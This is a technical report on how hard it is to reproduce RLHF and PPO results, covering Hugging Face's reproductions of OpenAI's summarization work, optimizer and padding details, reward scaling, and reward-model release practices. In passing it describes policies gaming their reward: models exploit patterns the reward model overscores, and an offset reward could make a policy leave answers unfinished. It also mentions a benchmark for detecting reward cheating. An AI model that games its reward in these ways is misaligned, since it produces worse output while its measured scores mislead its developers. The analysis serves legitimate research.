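Checking a published result is harder, because some of the necessary information isn't in the paper. An agent can fill a gap with the most common choice, which works if the authors made the same choice. It can also try the alternatives, but if a paper leaves out ten details and each has two reasonable options, there are 1,024 combinations. At one GPU-hour each, testing them all would take more than ten times the largest budget in RECLAIM. Several combinations might also give the published score by chance, and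 the agent couldn't tell which one the authors had used.

Even a skilled programmer can't guess which examples the authors removed from a dataset, which version of it they downloaded, or what preference labels a company never published. When Raff got stuck, he could write to the authors, and their answers seem to have made a great difference. An agent could email them too, but it would also depend on their replying.

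A failed reimplementation by an agent is also weak evidence against a paper. Suppose that 80% of papers are sound, and that an agent reproduces 15% of the sound ones and none of the others. After the agent fails, the probability that the paper is sound drops only from 80% to 77%. If the agent could reproduce 90% of sound papers, a failure would lower it to 29%. Agents will have to become much more reliable before their failures are useful evidence, and official code helps make them more reliable.

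Better agents may make official code more valuable. An agent with both the paper and the code can look for places where they disagree, which it can't do if the only code is its own, written from the paper. It could also write an independent version, compare the two and trace any difference in the results to a particular line of code. This should reassure authors who worry about the state of their code, since an agent can work with messy code far better than with no code.

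## Reproducing OpenAI's early RLHF results

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has led reproductions of two of OpenAI's early RLHF projects and documented them in unusual detail. OpenAI had released training code for the 2019 project, and Hugging Face's version produced almost the same training curves as the original. For the 2020 project, OpenAI had released data and the code to run the finished models, but not the code to train them. Hugging Face's models improved with size, as OpenAI's had, but the team had to guess at several steps.

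### What OpenAI released in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in a positive or a physically descriptive style. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. The main experiments used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

Labelers picked the best of four outputs at a time. With about 5,000 such choices per style, judges preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Summarization took 60,000 labels and went less well. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that OpenAI had asked the labelers only to ensure accuracy, and they preferred sentences copied whole from the text, so the models learned to copy.

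The paper links to its code. OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* (2019) contains scripts for training a reward model and then a policy, as well as human labels and trained models. Few of the papers in the repository counts provide all of these.

Even so, nobody could have repeated the main experiments with the released code. Ziegler and colleagues say that it only works with the 124M version of GPT-2. The labels compare outputs of the 774M model, so a user trains a small model on judgments of a larger model's writing. The code also covers only offline data collection, in which people label the model's outputs before training starts. It omits online collection, in which people keep labeling new outputs as the model improves. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the model trained with online collection to the offline one 71% of the time.

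### Rebuilding the 2019 code

OpenAI's instructions call for TensorFlow 1.13.1, a 2019 version of Google's machine-learning framework. OpenAI later moved the files to a different cloud provider and added a warning that the code "may no longer work".

In 2023, Huang, Liu and von Werra at Hugging Face got OpenAI's code to run, but only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 graphics processors. The program divides a large batch among eight processors and can't work through it in smaller pieces, so a single processor runs out of memory. Eight 16 GB V100s run out too, and the newer A100s don't work with the code's old version of TensorFlow. Only Amazon rented out the right machine, at $31.21 an hour. Some of OpenAI's text datasets were also corrupt or missing, so the team substituted similar public ones.

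They then wrote a new version in PyTorch, which most researchers now use, and Hugging Face describes another in JAX. According to Huang's repository, *lm-human-preference-details*, published under the username vwxyzjn, the new code was compared with the old using the same data, settings and starting weights. The comparison covered the two style tasks, with ten seeds each, and the curves were nearly identical across 17 measurements, including the reward, the KL divergence and several losses.

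This test is demanding because a program that reached the same final reward by a different route would fail it. The ten seeds also give an estimate of how much results vary between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues had no such estimate, so they left out error bars for their human evaluations.

Nobody judged the new model's writing, so the team reproduced the training behavior of a 124M model but not the finding that people prefer the output of a 774M model. OpenAI's 2019 runs weren't available for comparison, so the curves for the old code come from a re-run with substitute text. Because the team wrote the new program from the old one, their success doesn't show that the paper alone would have been enough to reproduce the results.

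Hugging Face found training on the Reddit summarization task slow and brittle. A run took almost four days and would cost close to $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward went up, but the policy didn't learn to copy sentences as Ziegler and colleagues had reported, and its summaries were poor. The linked logs are stored with the runs of OpenAI's old program, so the failure probably came from re-running that program, not from a mistake in the new code. This isn't very surprising, since the released code trains a much smaller model without online labels, and Ziegler and colleagues had found that offline training often gave inaccurate summaries.

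### Two versions of Adam

The new code didn't match at first, because PyTorch and TensorFlow implement Adam differently. Adam is an optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v), and it moves the weight by roughly αm/√v, where α is the learning rate. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by a number close to zero.

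Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Adam corrects this by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of the update and β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change. PyTorch adds ε after it has corrected v, and TensorFlow adds it before. If m̂ is the corrected average and c = √(1 − β₂ᵗ), the steps are

PyTorch: α·m̂·c / (√v + ε·c)

TensorFlow: α·m̂·c / (√v + ε)

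Hugging Face discusses the case where both programs set ε to 10⁻⁵ but doesn't give a value for β₂. With the usual default of 0.999, c is √0.001, or about 0.032, at the first update, so the effective ε is about 32 times larger in TensorFlow.

Suppose that the first gradient for some weight is also 10⁻⁵. Then √v is 0.032 × 10⁻⁵. In PyTorch, √v and ε·c are equal, and the step is α/2. In TensorFlow, ε is much larger than √v, and the step is only about 0.031α. The PyTorch step is therefore about 16 times larger. How much this matters depends on the size of the gradient:

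| First gradient | PyTorch step | TensorFlow step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0099α | 0.00032α | 31 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.50α | 0.031α | 16 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.99α | 0.76α | 1.3 |

The difference fades as training goes on. After 1,000 updates, TensorFlow's effective ε is only 1.26 times larger. With the settings in Ziegler and colleagues' paper, policy training for the style tasks takes about 7,800 updates, so most of it is unaffected. But the reward model trains for only 625 updates, going through 5,000 labels once in batches of eight. If its training used the same ε, TensorFlow's effective value was still about 1.5 times larger at the last update.

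To measure the real effect, Hugging Face recorded the old program's prompts, responses and rewards, and compared the optimizers after two epochs of policy training:

| Measurement | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of token probabilities that PPO clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
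| Largest increase in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

In full training runs with the smallest GPT-2, the two optimizers performed about equally well. With the much larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam made the KL divergence spike, and it reached 17.5 in one run, though the target for these tasks was 6.

Neither version is a bug, because the paper that introduced Adam contains both formulas. A reader who looks up the reference for "we used Adam" therefore still can't tell which one to use. Hugging Face could identify the problem because it had the old program's numbers for the same inputs. Someone with only OpenAI's paper would have seen somewhat unstable training and had dozens of possible explanations for it.

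Some differences between frameworks have little effect. When computing variance, PyTorch divides by n − 1 by default, while TensorFlow's function divides by n. In Hugging Face's example with nine numbers, PyTorch gives 0.075 and TensorFlow gives 0.067. But OpenAI's code computes the variance over a whole batch, and for 1,024 responses of 24 tokens the results differ by about 0.004%.

### The TL;DR reproduction

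OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) again used Reddit posts, which often end with the poster's own short summary, labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). This gives researchers a large supply of human-written summaries. The paper's repository includes the filtered posts and 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. Its code runs the supervised baseline, the reward model and the finished policy, so a user can generate and score summaries, but there are no instructions for training.

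*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues at Hugging Face and several other institutions, reproduces OpenAI's training and lists 25 implementation details. The team used openly available Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and trained each size with four seeds. OpenAI had searched for the best learning rate separately at each stage of training. The reproduction used a single rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for all three stages, so anyone repeating the work has fewer settings to guess.

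The supervised stage used 116,722 posts with their summaries, and the reward model was trained on 92,858 comparisons. It isn't clear why that number is so much larger than OpenAI's 64,832. In the last stage, the policy generated a million summaries. GPT-3.5 compared the final summaries with the human-written ones, with the order within each pair randomized.

| Result | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
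| Reward model agrees with human labels (Reddit) | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Reward model agrees with human labels (news articles) | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Reward model agrees with GPT-3.5 | about 37% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The main finding is that results improved with model size at every stage, as OpenAI had reported. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3B policy, but they are at least twice its size, so this doesn't show that the new recipe is as good as OpenAI's.

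OpenAI's study relied on human judges, and a language model's ratings may differ from theirs. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and longer summaries won more often. When Hugging Face compared summaries of similar length, the trained policies still won more often, so length explains only part of the gain.

Two of the four 1B runs failed. Their KL divergence from the supervised model rose to about 50 and 85, but at β = 0.05 the penalty was only 2.5 and 4.25. The extra reward more than offset this, so these runs scored better than the other two on the training objective. But the policy had started to write whole sentences without spaces between the words, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Someone who could afford only one run at this size might have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't,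 depending on which run they got.

The 1B reward model's 37% agreement with GPT-3.5 is very odd, because it is worse than chance and the same model agrees with people 63% of the time. Hugging Face interprets this to mean that the small model learned different preferences. If all sizes judged the same pairs, though, the 1B and 2.8B reward models would have to disagree on at least 35% of them despite having trained on the same labels, so a mistake in this one comparison seems at least as likely as that interpretation.

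Hugging Face was also puzzled that the reward models did well on comparisons where the labeler had recorded very low confidence. The 6.9B model agreed with 79.5% of the labels at confidence 1, 58% to 59% at confidence 4 and 6, and 76.5% at confidence 9. No results appear for 5. Most likely, the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, with 5 as a tie. OpenAI's published example fits this, since the labeler chose the second summary and the confidence is 8. If so, OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence about the scale to its description of the data.

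### Details of the reward model

A language model with a scoring layer produces a score at every token, and only one of these scores is used as the reward. In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, every input had the same length, and the code used the score at the last token. Summaries vary in length, so the TL;DR reproduction uses the score at the end-of-text token, which marks where a text stops.

Reading the reward model's score even a token or two too early can change it a lot. For one summary in Hugging Face's paper, which ends with "leave me alone?", the score is 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". The correct token is also easy to mistake. Hugging Face wrote in its 2023 study that OpenAI's 2020 code reads the token before the end-of-text token, but in the 2024 study that it reads the end-of-text token itself.

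A summary without an end-of-text token has no meaningful score, so the reproduction gives it a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish in time. This penalty is a guess about what OpenAI did in 2020, modeled on the 2019 paper, which gave −1 to any continuation without a period in the right place.

Padding tokens can also cause problems. A program that processes many texts at once adds them to the shorter texts so that all have the same length. GPT-2 has no padding token, so many programmers use the end-of-text token instead. Supervised training ignores padding, so it then ignores the real end-of-text token as well, and the model may never learn to stop. OpenAI's 2019 code avoided this by using a number outside the model's vocabulary as padding, and the TL;DR reproduction adds a separate padding token.

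The code must also keep padding from shifting the positions of the real tokens, because the model uses those positions. Hugging Face matched the 2019 model's raw outputs almost exactly by setting the positions by hand. When it also did this during text generation, where its library already adjusts them, the output collapsed. If the positions are correct, the choice of padding side hardly matters, and it changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

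The scoring layer is new, so it has no pretrained weights. OpenAI's code sets the layer's bias to zero and draws its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width of the model. OpenAI's 2020 paper gives the distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), which matches the code if the second number is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), as it usually is in this notation. Hugging Face, which puts the standard deviation there instead, calls the missing square root a typo. A programmer who used the paper's 1/(d + 1) as the standard deviation for the 124M model, which has a width of 768, would start with weights about 28 times too small.

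OpenAI's 2019 code normalized both the mean and the variance of the scores. In 2020, OpenAI only shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and the reproduction does the same. Shifting every score equally wouldn't change which policy is best, but unfinished summaries get a fixed reward of −1. If ordinary summaries scored around −5, the policy could get a higher reward by never finishing one.

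Unless the variance of the reward scores is fixed, the strength of the KL penalty also differs between reward models. On the validation data, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.36 for the 2.8B model and 1.91 for the 6.9B model. Relative to that spread, the penalty was about 40% stronger for the 2.8B model.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be off. PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update. With dropout on, the same model gives different probabilities each time, so the comparison would show a change even if the model hadn't been updated. Ziegler and colleagues state in their paper that they turned dropout off for both the reward model and the policy, so readers didn't need the code to learn this detail.

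### The earlier trlX attempt

Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial written soon after ChatGPT came out, had already tried to recreate the TL;DR results. It used CarperAI's trlX training library and the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It worked from the same OpenAI release but handled several of the details above differently.

The tutorial's code uses the end-of-text token as padding. It also trains the reward model on many tokens instead of one. It finds the first token where the two summaries differ, compares the scores at every position from there to the end of the longer summary, and averages the losses. If one summary has 20 tokens and the other 30, about ten of these comparisons compare a real token with padding. A comment in the code incorrectly says that only the last value before the padding counts. A reader noticed part of the problem and asked why training uses an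 average when the final reward comes from the last token alone.

To normalize scores, the tutorial subtracts the score of the human summary of the same post, while OpenAI subtracted one average from every score. In theory this difference doesn't affect the best policy, because both methods shift the scores of all summaries of a given post by the same amount, but it can affect training. The tutorial also starts PPO's value model, which predicts future reward, from the supervised model, whereas OpenAI started it from the reward model.

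The attempt may still have succeeded. The average reward rose during training. The trained policy had lower ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the human summaries, than the supervised model, and OpenAI had reported the same trend. But a policy that had learned to write nonsense would also score lower. The tutorial provides sample summaries for readers to compare but no preference test, so it can't show whether training made the summaries better. It worked well enough as a demonstration of the library, which was probably its main purpose.

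### What the papers alone would have allowed

A good programmer could have built a working RLHF system from the 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues give the learning rates, the batch sizes, the number of training episodes, the KL penalty and the formula for adjusting β during training. Their printed loss for the reward model lacks a minus sign, so minimizing it would teach the model to prefer the options people rejected, but anyone who knows the subject would notice the error. For PPO, they name an existing implementation and say they used "default values for the other parameters", so their description of the algorithm is incomplete without that code.

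The released code specified many smaller details, such as the padding token and the starting weights. Most importantly, it let Hugging Face produce reference numbers. A reimplementation can run without errors and earn a rising reward but still differ from the original, and comparing the two is the most direct way to find out.

The labels would have been even harder to replace. When picking the best of four options in the sentiment and Reddit tasks, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labelers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the Reddit ones, where random guessing would give 25%.

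Without training code for the 2020 project, Hugging Face had to infer some steps from indirect evidence. OpenAI had trained its policies on a million episodes, but the dataset has only 116,722 posts, so the team inferred that OpenAI went through it about eight and a half times. OpenAI's released policy always finished its summaries within 48 tokens, which suggested that OpenAI had penalized longer ones during training. The team borrowed other parts of PPO from the 2019 project's training code. Because that code filled some of the gaps in the later release, the success of the TL;DR reproduction is only weak evidence that researchers can reproduce results without training code.

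These results come from two style tasks and one kind of summary, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. Hugging Face chose summarization because short texts are quick to generate and fairly easy to judge. Long chatbot answers or code would take longer to generate and be harder to judge.

The people involved also had far more expertise and computing power than typical readers. Huang's GitHub profile, under the name vwxyzjn, lists a doctorate in reinforcement learning and an earlier guide to 37 implementation details of PPO. Hugging Face could supply a cluster of H100 processors. A student with one graphics card and the two papers would probably have made much less progress.

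The reproductions also don't show which details are essential. Hugging Face tried to match nearly every detail at once, so its overall success provides little evidence about any single choice, and some of the details it lists may make no difference. Testing this requires changing one detail at a time and retraining.

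## Experiments on choices that papers leave out

Researchers test whether an unreported detail matters by changing it, keeping the algorithm the same and training again. Most of these experiments use simulated robots or video games, where training takes far less compute than it does for a language model. In some, changing the code around an algorithm affected the score more than switching to another algorithm. There is less evidence for language models, but a 2023 study of PPO found that the KL penalty was critical to stable training.

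### Seeds and codebases

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained simulated robots with several popular algorithms. In the HalfCheetah task, a two-legged robot has to run forward, and the policy is a small network that moves its joints. They trained this policy ten times with TRPO, which PPO was developed to improve on, and changed only the random seed. Then they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, as if the groups had used different algorithms.

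The paper doesn't explain how the groups were chosen, which affects what the result means. If ten scores come from a single bell curve, comparing the five best with the other five typically gives a p-value of about 0.003. A random split would rarely produce such a large gap. Even so, five runs can evidently mislead, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement-learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some papers also reported only the best few runs from a larger set, which can create the same kind of gap.

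Henderson and colleagues also ran three public versions of TRPO with the same settings, five times each. Hopper is a one-legged robot.

| TRPO code | Average reward on HalfCheetah | Average reward on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code from 2015 | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

OpenAI's version of TRPO scored worst on HalfCheetah and best on Hopper, so it isn't simply a bad copy. Someone trying to show that a new algorithm beats TRPO on HalfCheetah could honestly report a baseline of either 205 or 1,939, depending on which version they ran. Henderson and colleagues mention some differences between the programs, such as the optimizer for the network that predicts future reward. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that they didn't investigate which details caused the gaps in scores.

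Settings can also depend on each other. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network and changed nothing else, its average reward on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. Each update moved the policy about 34 times as far, measured by KL divergence. A lower learning rate might have fixed this, so if a paper reports the network's size but not the learning rate, a reader's reimplementation can fail completely.

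### Code-level choices in PPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the details behind such differences by comparing OpenAI's standard PPO code with the paper that introduced PPO. They found nine additions in the code that the paper barely describes or leaves out. For example, the code divides the rewards by a running standard deviation, draws the starting weights with a special method, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training.

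Engstrom and colleagues tested four additions in all 16 combinations because they didn't have the computing power to test all 512 combinations of nine. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents with it. The reward scaling, starting weights and learning-rate schedule all had a significant effect.

They then added PPO's extras to TRPO and removed them from PPO. This separates the effect of the extras from the effect of the algorithm. Each figure below is the average reward of at least 80 agents:

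| Algorithm | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

A programmer who implemented only the core of PPO would get 15% to 17% less reward than with the standard code. On Walker2d, this core version does no better than plain TRPO, so all of PPO's advantage there comes from what the standard code adds to the core.

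The comparison is slightly biased toward TRPO because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but used OpenAI's standard combination for PPO. TRPO's lead on Humanoid may therefore be partly due to better tuning. This bias doesn't affect the comparison of PPO with and without its extras.

The extras also change how PPO works. PPO is supposed to keep updates small by clipping. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. But the new and old probabilities are equal at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, whose size depends on the optimizer and its settings. In every version of PPO that Engstrom and colleagues measured, the largest changes exceeded the limit. A version with tuned extras and no clipping scored higher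 on all three tasks than the version with clipping and no extras.

### The same algorithm in different libraries

Most researchers use a library for PPO rather than writing it themselves. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of library matters. The experiment used five popular libraries with matching settings to train PPO agents on 56 Atari games. With five agents per game and library, this took 1,400 training runs.

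In three libraries (Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines), half of the agents scored higher than a professional human tester. In the other two, RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did. Hundal and colleagues suspect serious bugs in those two, but they looked for causes mainly in the three better libraries.

These three performed about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, about three such differences would occur by chance. At least one large difference came from the time limit on each game. OpenAI Baselines let a game run longer than the other two did, and its average score on Atlantis was 2.1 million, compared with about 0.9 million for each of the others. When Hundal and colleagues set the same time limit, the score fell to 0.85 million. The limit is in the code that runs the game, so a reader could check every line of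 the PPO algorithm and miss it.

Setting the same limit removed three of the nine differences. The libraries also used PyTorch and TensorFlow functions that limit large gradients differently, but the gaps remained when the team switched this step off. Some framework differences are therefore harmless, but it's hard to know in advance which ones. The difference between the two versions of Adam, by contrast, made Hugging Face's large GPT-2 runs unstable.

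Changing libraries can also change a study's conclusions. An earlier study had recommended settings for DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, on HalfCheetah. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of its comparisons with a different library and got different results in two. For example, the network that had clearly been the best was now no better than a smaller one. They also found 23 papers that assumed implementations are interchangeable, including some that used different implementations on the two sides of a comparison.

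The percentages from Atari shouldn't be applied to RLHF, which uses much larger models and a very different kind of reward. But the problem is the same, because libraries for language models also have defaults that their users may never look at. A paper can report the library's name and exact version in one line.

### PPO for language models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues tested many of PPO's details on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They started each run from the same fine-tuned model, trained it mainly on a subset of their Chinese data, and changed parts of the PPO code.

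The usual measures didn't show when a run had failed. In a run with ordinary PPO, the training loss stabilized and the reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 didn't find the answers better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Longer answers, growing KL divergence from the starting model, and falling perplexity were better signs that a policy was failing. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so low perplexity meant that the policy had settled into a few patterns.

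| Choice | What Zheng and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Kept training stable for longer, critical to stability |
| Shifting rewards to mean 0, scaling them and cutting off extreme values | More stable than ordinary PPO, though some settings were stable only temporarily |
| Only dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No real improvement |
| PPO's own clipping limit | Little effect |
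| Starting the value model from the reward model or the supervised model | Similar results in the end |
| Starting the policy without supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |
| Bonus for varied output (entropy bonus) | Worked with one cut-off value, failed when that value changed by 10% |

The result for the value model suggests that the trlX tutorial did little harm by starting it from a different model than OpenAI had.

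Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation helped Engstrom and colleagues' robots but not this language model, possibly because a robot receives a reward at every step, while the reward model gives a single score to a whole answer. Researchers therefore can't simply copy a list of important details from one field to another.

The final recipe combined the choices that had worked best. Human judges preferred its English answers to those of the supervised model 44% to 30% on ordinary requests and 62% to 5% on harmful ones, with the rest ties. Because the supervised model had no PPO training, this comparison doesn't show how much each choice contributed. For most of the choices, the evidence is the training curves, and Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they repeated those runs with other seeds.

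Their finding about the KL penalty also appears to conflict with earlier work by Anthropic, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw little effect. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05, which looks 50 times stronger. But if the spread of Anthropic's rewards was also 50 times smaller, the two penalties were equally strong.

### Why β alone is not enough

The effect of reward scale follows from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximize

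J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Define a new policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting it into the objective leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*. In this formula, the reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

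Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives A 20% of the time. The best policy's odds are

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = (0.2/0.8)·exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A scores 0.5, B scores 0.3 and β is 0.1, the odds are 0.25·e², or about 1.85, so the best policy gives A 65% of the time. Other values give the following results:

| Change | Reward for A | Reward for B | β | Best policy's probability of A |
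|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 65% |
| Double the rewards | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Halve β | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 93% |
| Double both | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 65% |
| Add 10 to the rewards | 10.5 | 10.3 | 0.1 | 65% |

Two papers could both report β = 0.1 even though their training objectives favor quite different policies. To make β comparable, authors can also report the standard deviation of the rewards on a named set of outputs, measured after any normalization. They should also state whether the code sums or averages the tokens' log ratios. For a 50-token answer, averaging makes the penalty 50 times weaker.

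Adding 10 to every answer's reward doesn't change the best policy, because only the differences between rewards matter. The shift does matter if the code gives some answers a fixed score, such as the −1 for unfinished summaries in the TL;DR reproduction. Suppose the reference model leaves 10% of its answers unfinished, every finished answer scores 1, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5. The best policy then leaves only 0.2% unfinished. If the reward model's scores are all 3 points lower, finished answers score −2 while unfinished ones still get −1, and the best policy leaves 45% unfinished. The reward model's training loss and accuracy would be the same in both cases, so researchers couldn't use them to detect the problem.

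*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the subject, explains that PPO only approximates this best policy in practice. The scale of the rewards can therefore matter even when the formula implies that it shouldn't. Without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Yet when Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards for DDPG on HalfCheetah by less than 0.01, the agent failed to learn. Doubling both the rewards and β could similarly change a real RLHF run, for instance by doubling the values that the value model has to predict.

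### How large a gain has to be

Training data is another choice that papers often describe poorly. The OpenThoughts-Agent paper, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), notes that DeepSeek-V4's paper has more than 50 pages on the model and its training but only two paragraphs on the data. To test the effect of this choice, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning on eight datasets, each time starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The training tasks ranged from short programming puzzles to fixing bugs in real software.

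The average score on three benchmarks ranged from 14.1% with the worst dataset to 21.7% with the best. This 7.6-point range is much larger than the 2.0 points Raoof and colleagues give for variation between repeated runs, but it comes mostly from one dataset. The second-best dataset gave 17.4%, and the other six gave between 14.1% and 16.2%. The model scored about 15.1% before any reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether training on those six datasets helped, did nothing or made the model slightly worse.

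The 2.0 points are only a rough guide. Some of the variation comes from testing, and some may come from differences between the repeated runs other than chance. The published standard errors imply that testing alone gives the difference between two of these averages a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points, assuming that errors on the three benchmarks are independent.

Still, it's a useful check on small gains, including those in the same paper. Raoof and colleagues report that a model trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning outperforms their best 8-billion-parameter model trained with supervised learning only, averaging 27.9% against 27.4% on seven benchmarks. An average over seven benchmarks is probably steadier than one over three, but half a point is too little to establish which method is better. A tie would still be a good result for reinforcement learning,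 because that model used 15,000 training examples and the other used 100,000.

Confirming a small gain takes a lot of compute. Suppose two runs of the same recipe typically differ by 2 points, so the standard deviation of a single run is about 1.4. Researchers would then need about 32 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain at the usual 5% threshold. The main reinforcement-learning run in the OpenThoughts-Agent project took 46 hours on 24 A100 processors, so 64 such runs would use about 70,000 GPU-hours. Few groups can devote that much compute to confirming a one-point gain, so researchers should be more cautious about claiming one.

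### Is a sensitive method a weak method?

If a 10% change to one number can ruin a training run, it's reasonable to blame the method as well as the paper that left out the number. Henderson and colleagues called for algorithms that automatically adapt to settings such as reward scale. Someone who can do only one run is usually better off with a method that works with rough settings than with one that is slightly better when perfectly tuned.

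Readers can't know that a method is fragile unless someone reports the details and what happened when they changed. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the entropy bonus helps. Zheng and colleagues published the settings that worked and those that failed, suggested that the bonus's sensitivity to its settings explained the disagreement, and recommended the KL penalty instead. If they had published only the setting that worked, the next team would have had to discover the problem itself.

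The bonus may be less sensitive to small changes than it appears. In the TL;DR reproduction, two of the four runs with the smallest model failed even though all four used the same settings, so a failure after a 10% change could also be due to chance. Running more seeds would show whether the change caused the failure.

Sensitivity to unreported choices isn't always a defect in the method. No algorithm can be expected to work if the code reads the reward at the wrong token. The extra techniques that Engstrom and colleagues found in PPO did improve performance, but researchers had credited the gains to clipping because the PPO paper emphasized it.

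The objection therefore justifies looking for more robust methods, but not leaving out details. With modest extra compute, a paper could show how sensitive its results are to β by reporting them at half and twice the chosen value, with a few seeds for each.

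## What reward-model papers release, and the tools they share

Reward-model papers often release something useful, but seldom everything needed to repeat the work. Some groups publish trained weights without the preference data, some publish only labels, and some promise to release their code later. Researchers fill the gaps with shared libraries, benchmarks and a few public reward models. This saves a lot of work, but it also spreads mistakes and makes many projects depend on the same models.

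### Nine release records

Some reward-model papers release code or data. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, links to its code, dataset and leaderboard directly below the abstract. *HelpSteer2-Preference* came with new preference labels and written explanations for them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models and a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. The download links in Skywork's announcement lead to the weights, a GitHub page and the paper, but not to the preference pairs.

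DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes out its judgments, in April 2025. The researchers intended to make the models open source but gave no timeline, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *DeepSeek unveils new AI reasoning method*. The models are now on Hugging Face and ModelScope, and DeepSeek recommends the 16B and 27B versions for local use.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in June 2025. Another group had reported results on its test cases by May 2026, so the lag before another group used it was at most 11 months and probably much shorter.

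In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) planned to provide data first and the full code later, "subject to internal approval". Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) promise data and code upon publication for *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for detecting models that cheat to earn a reward.

| Paper | First version | Promise or link | What is public | Lag |
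|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning paper | 2019 | Link to code | Training code for the smallest model, labels, trained models | None apparent |
| OpenAI's summarization paper | 2020 | Link to data and code | Posts, comparisons, code for running the models | Training code still missing |
| *RewardBench* | March 2024 | Links to code, data and leaderboard | The same | None apparent |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 2024 | Preference labels and explanations | The same, according to the abstract | None apparent |
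| DeepSeek-GRM | April 2025 | Open models, no date | Model weights | Unknown |
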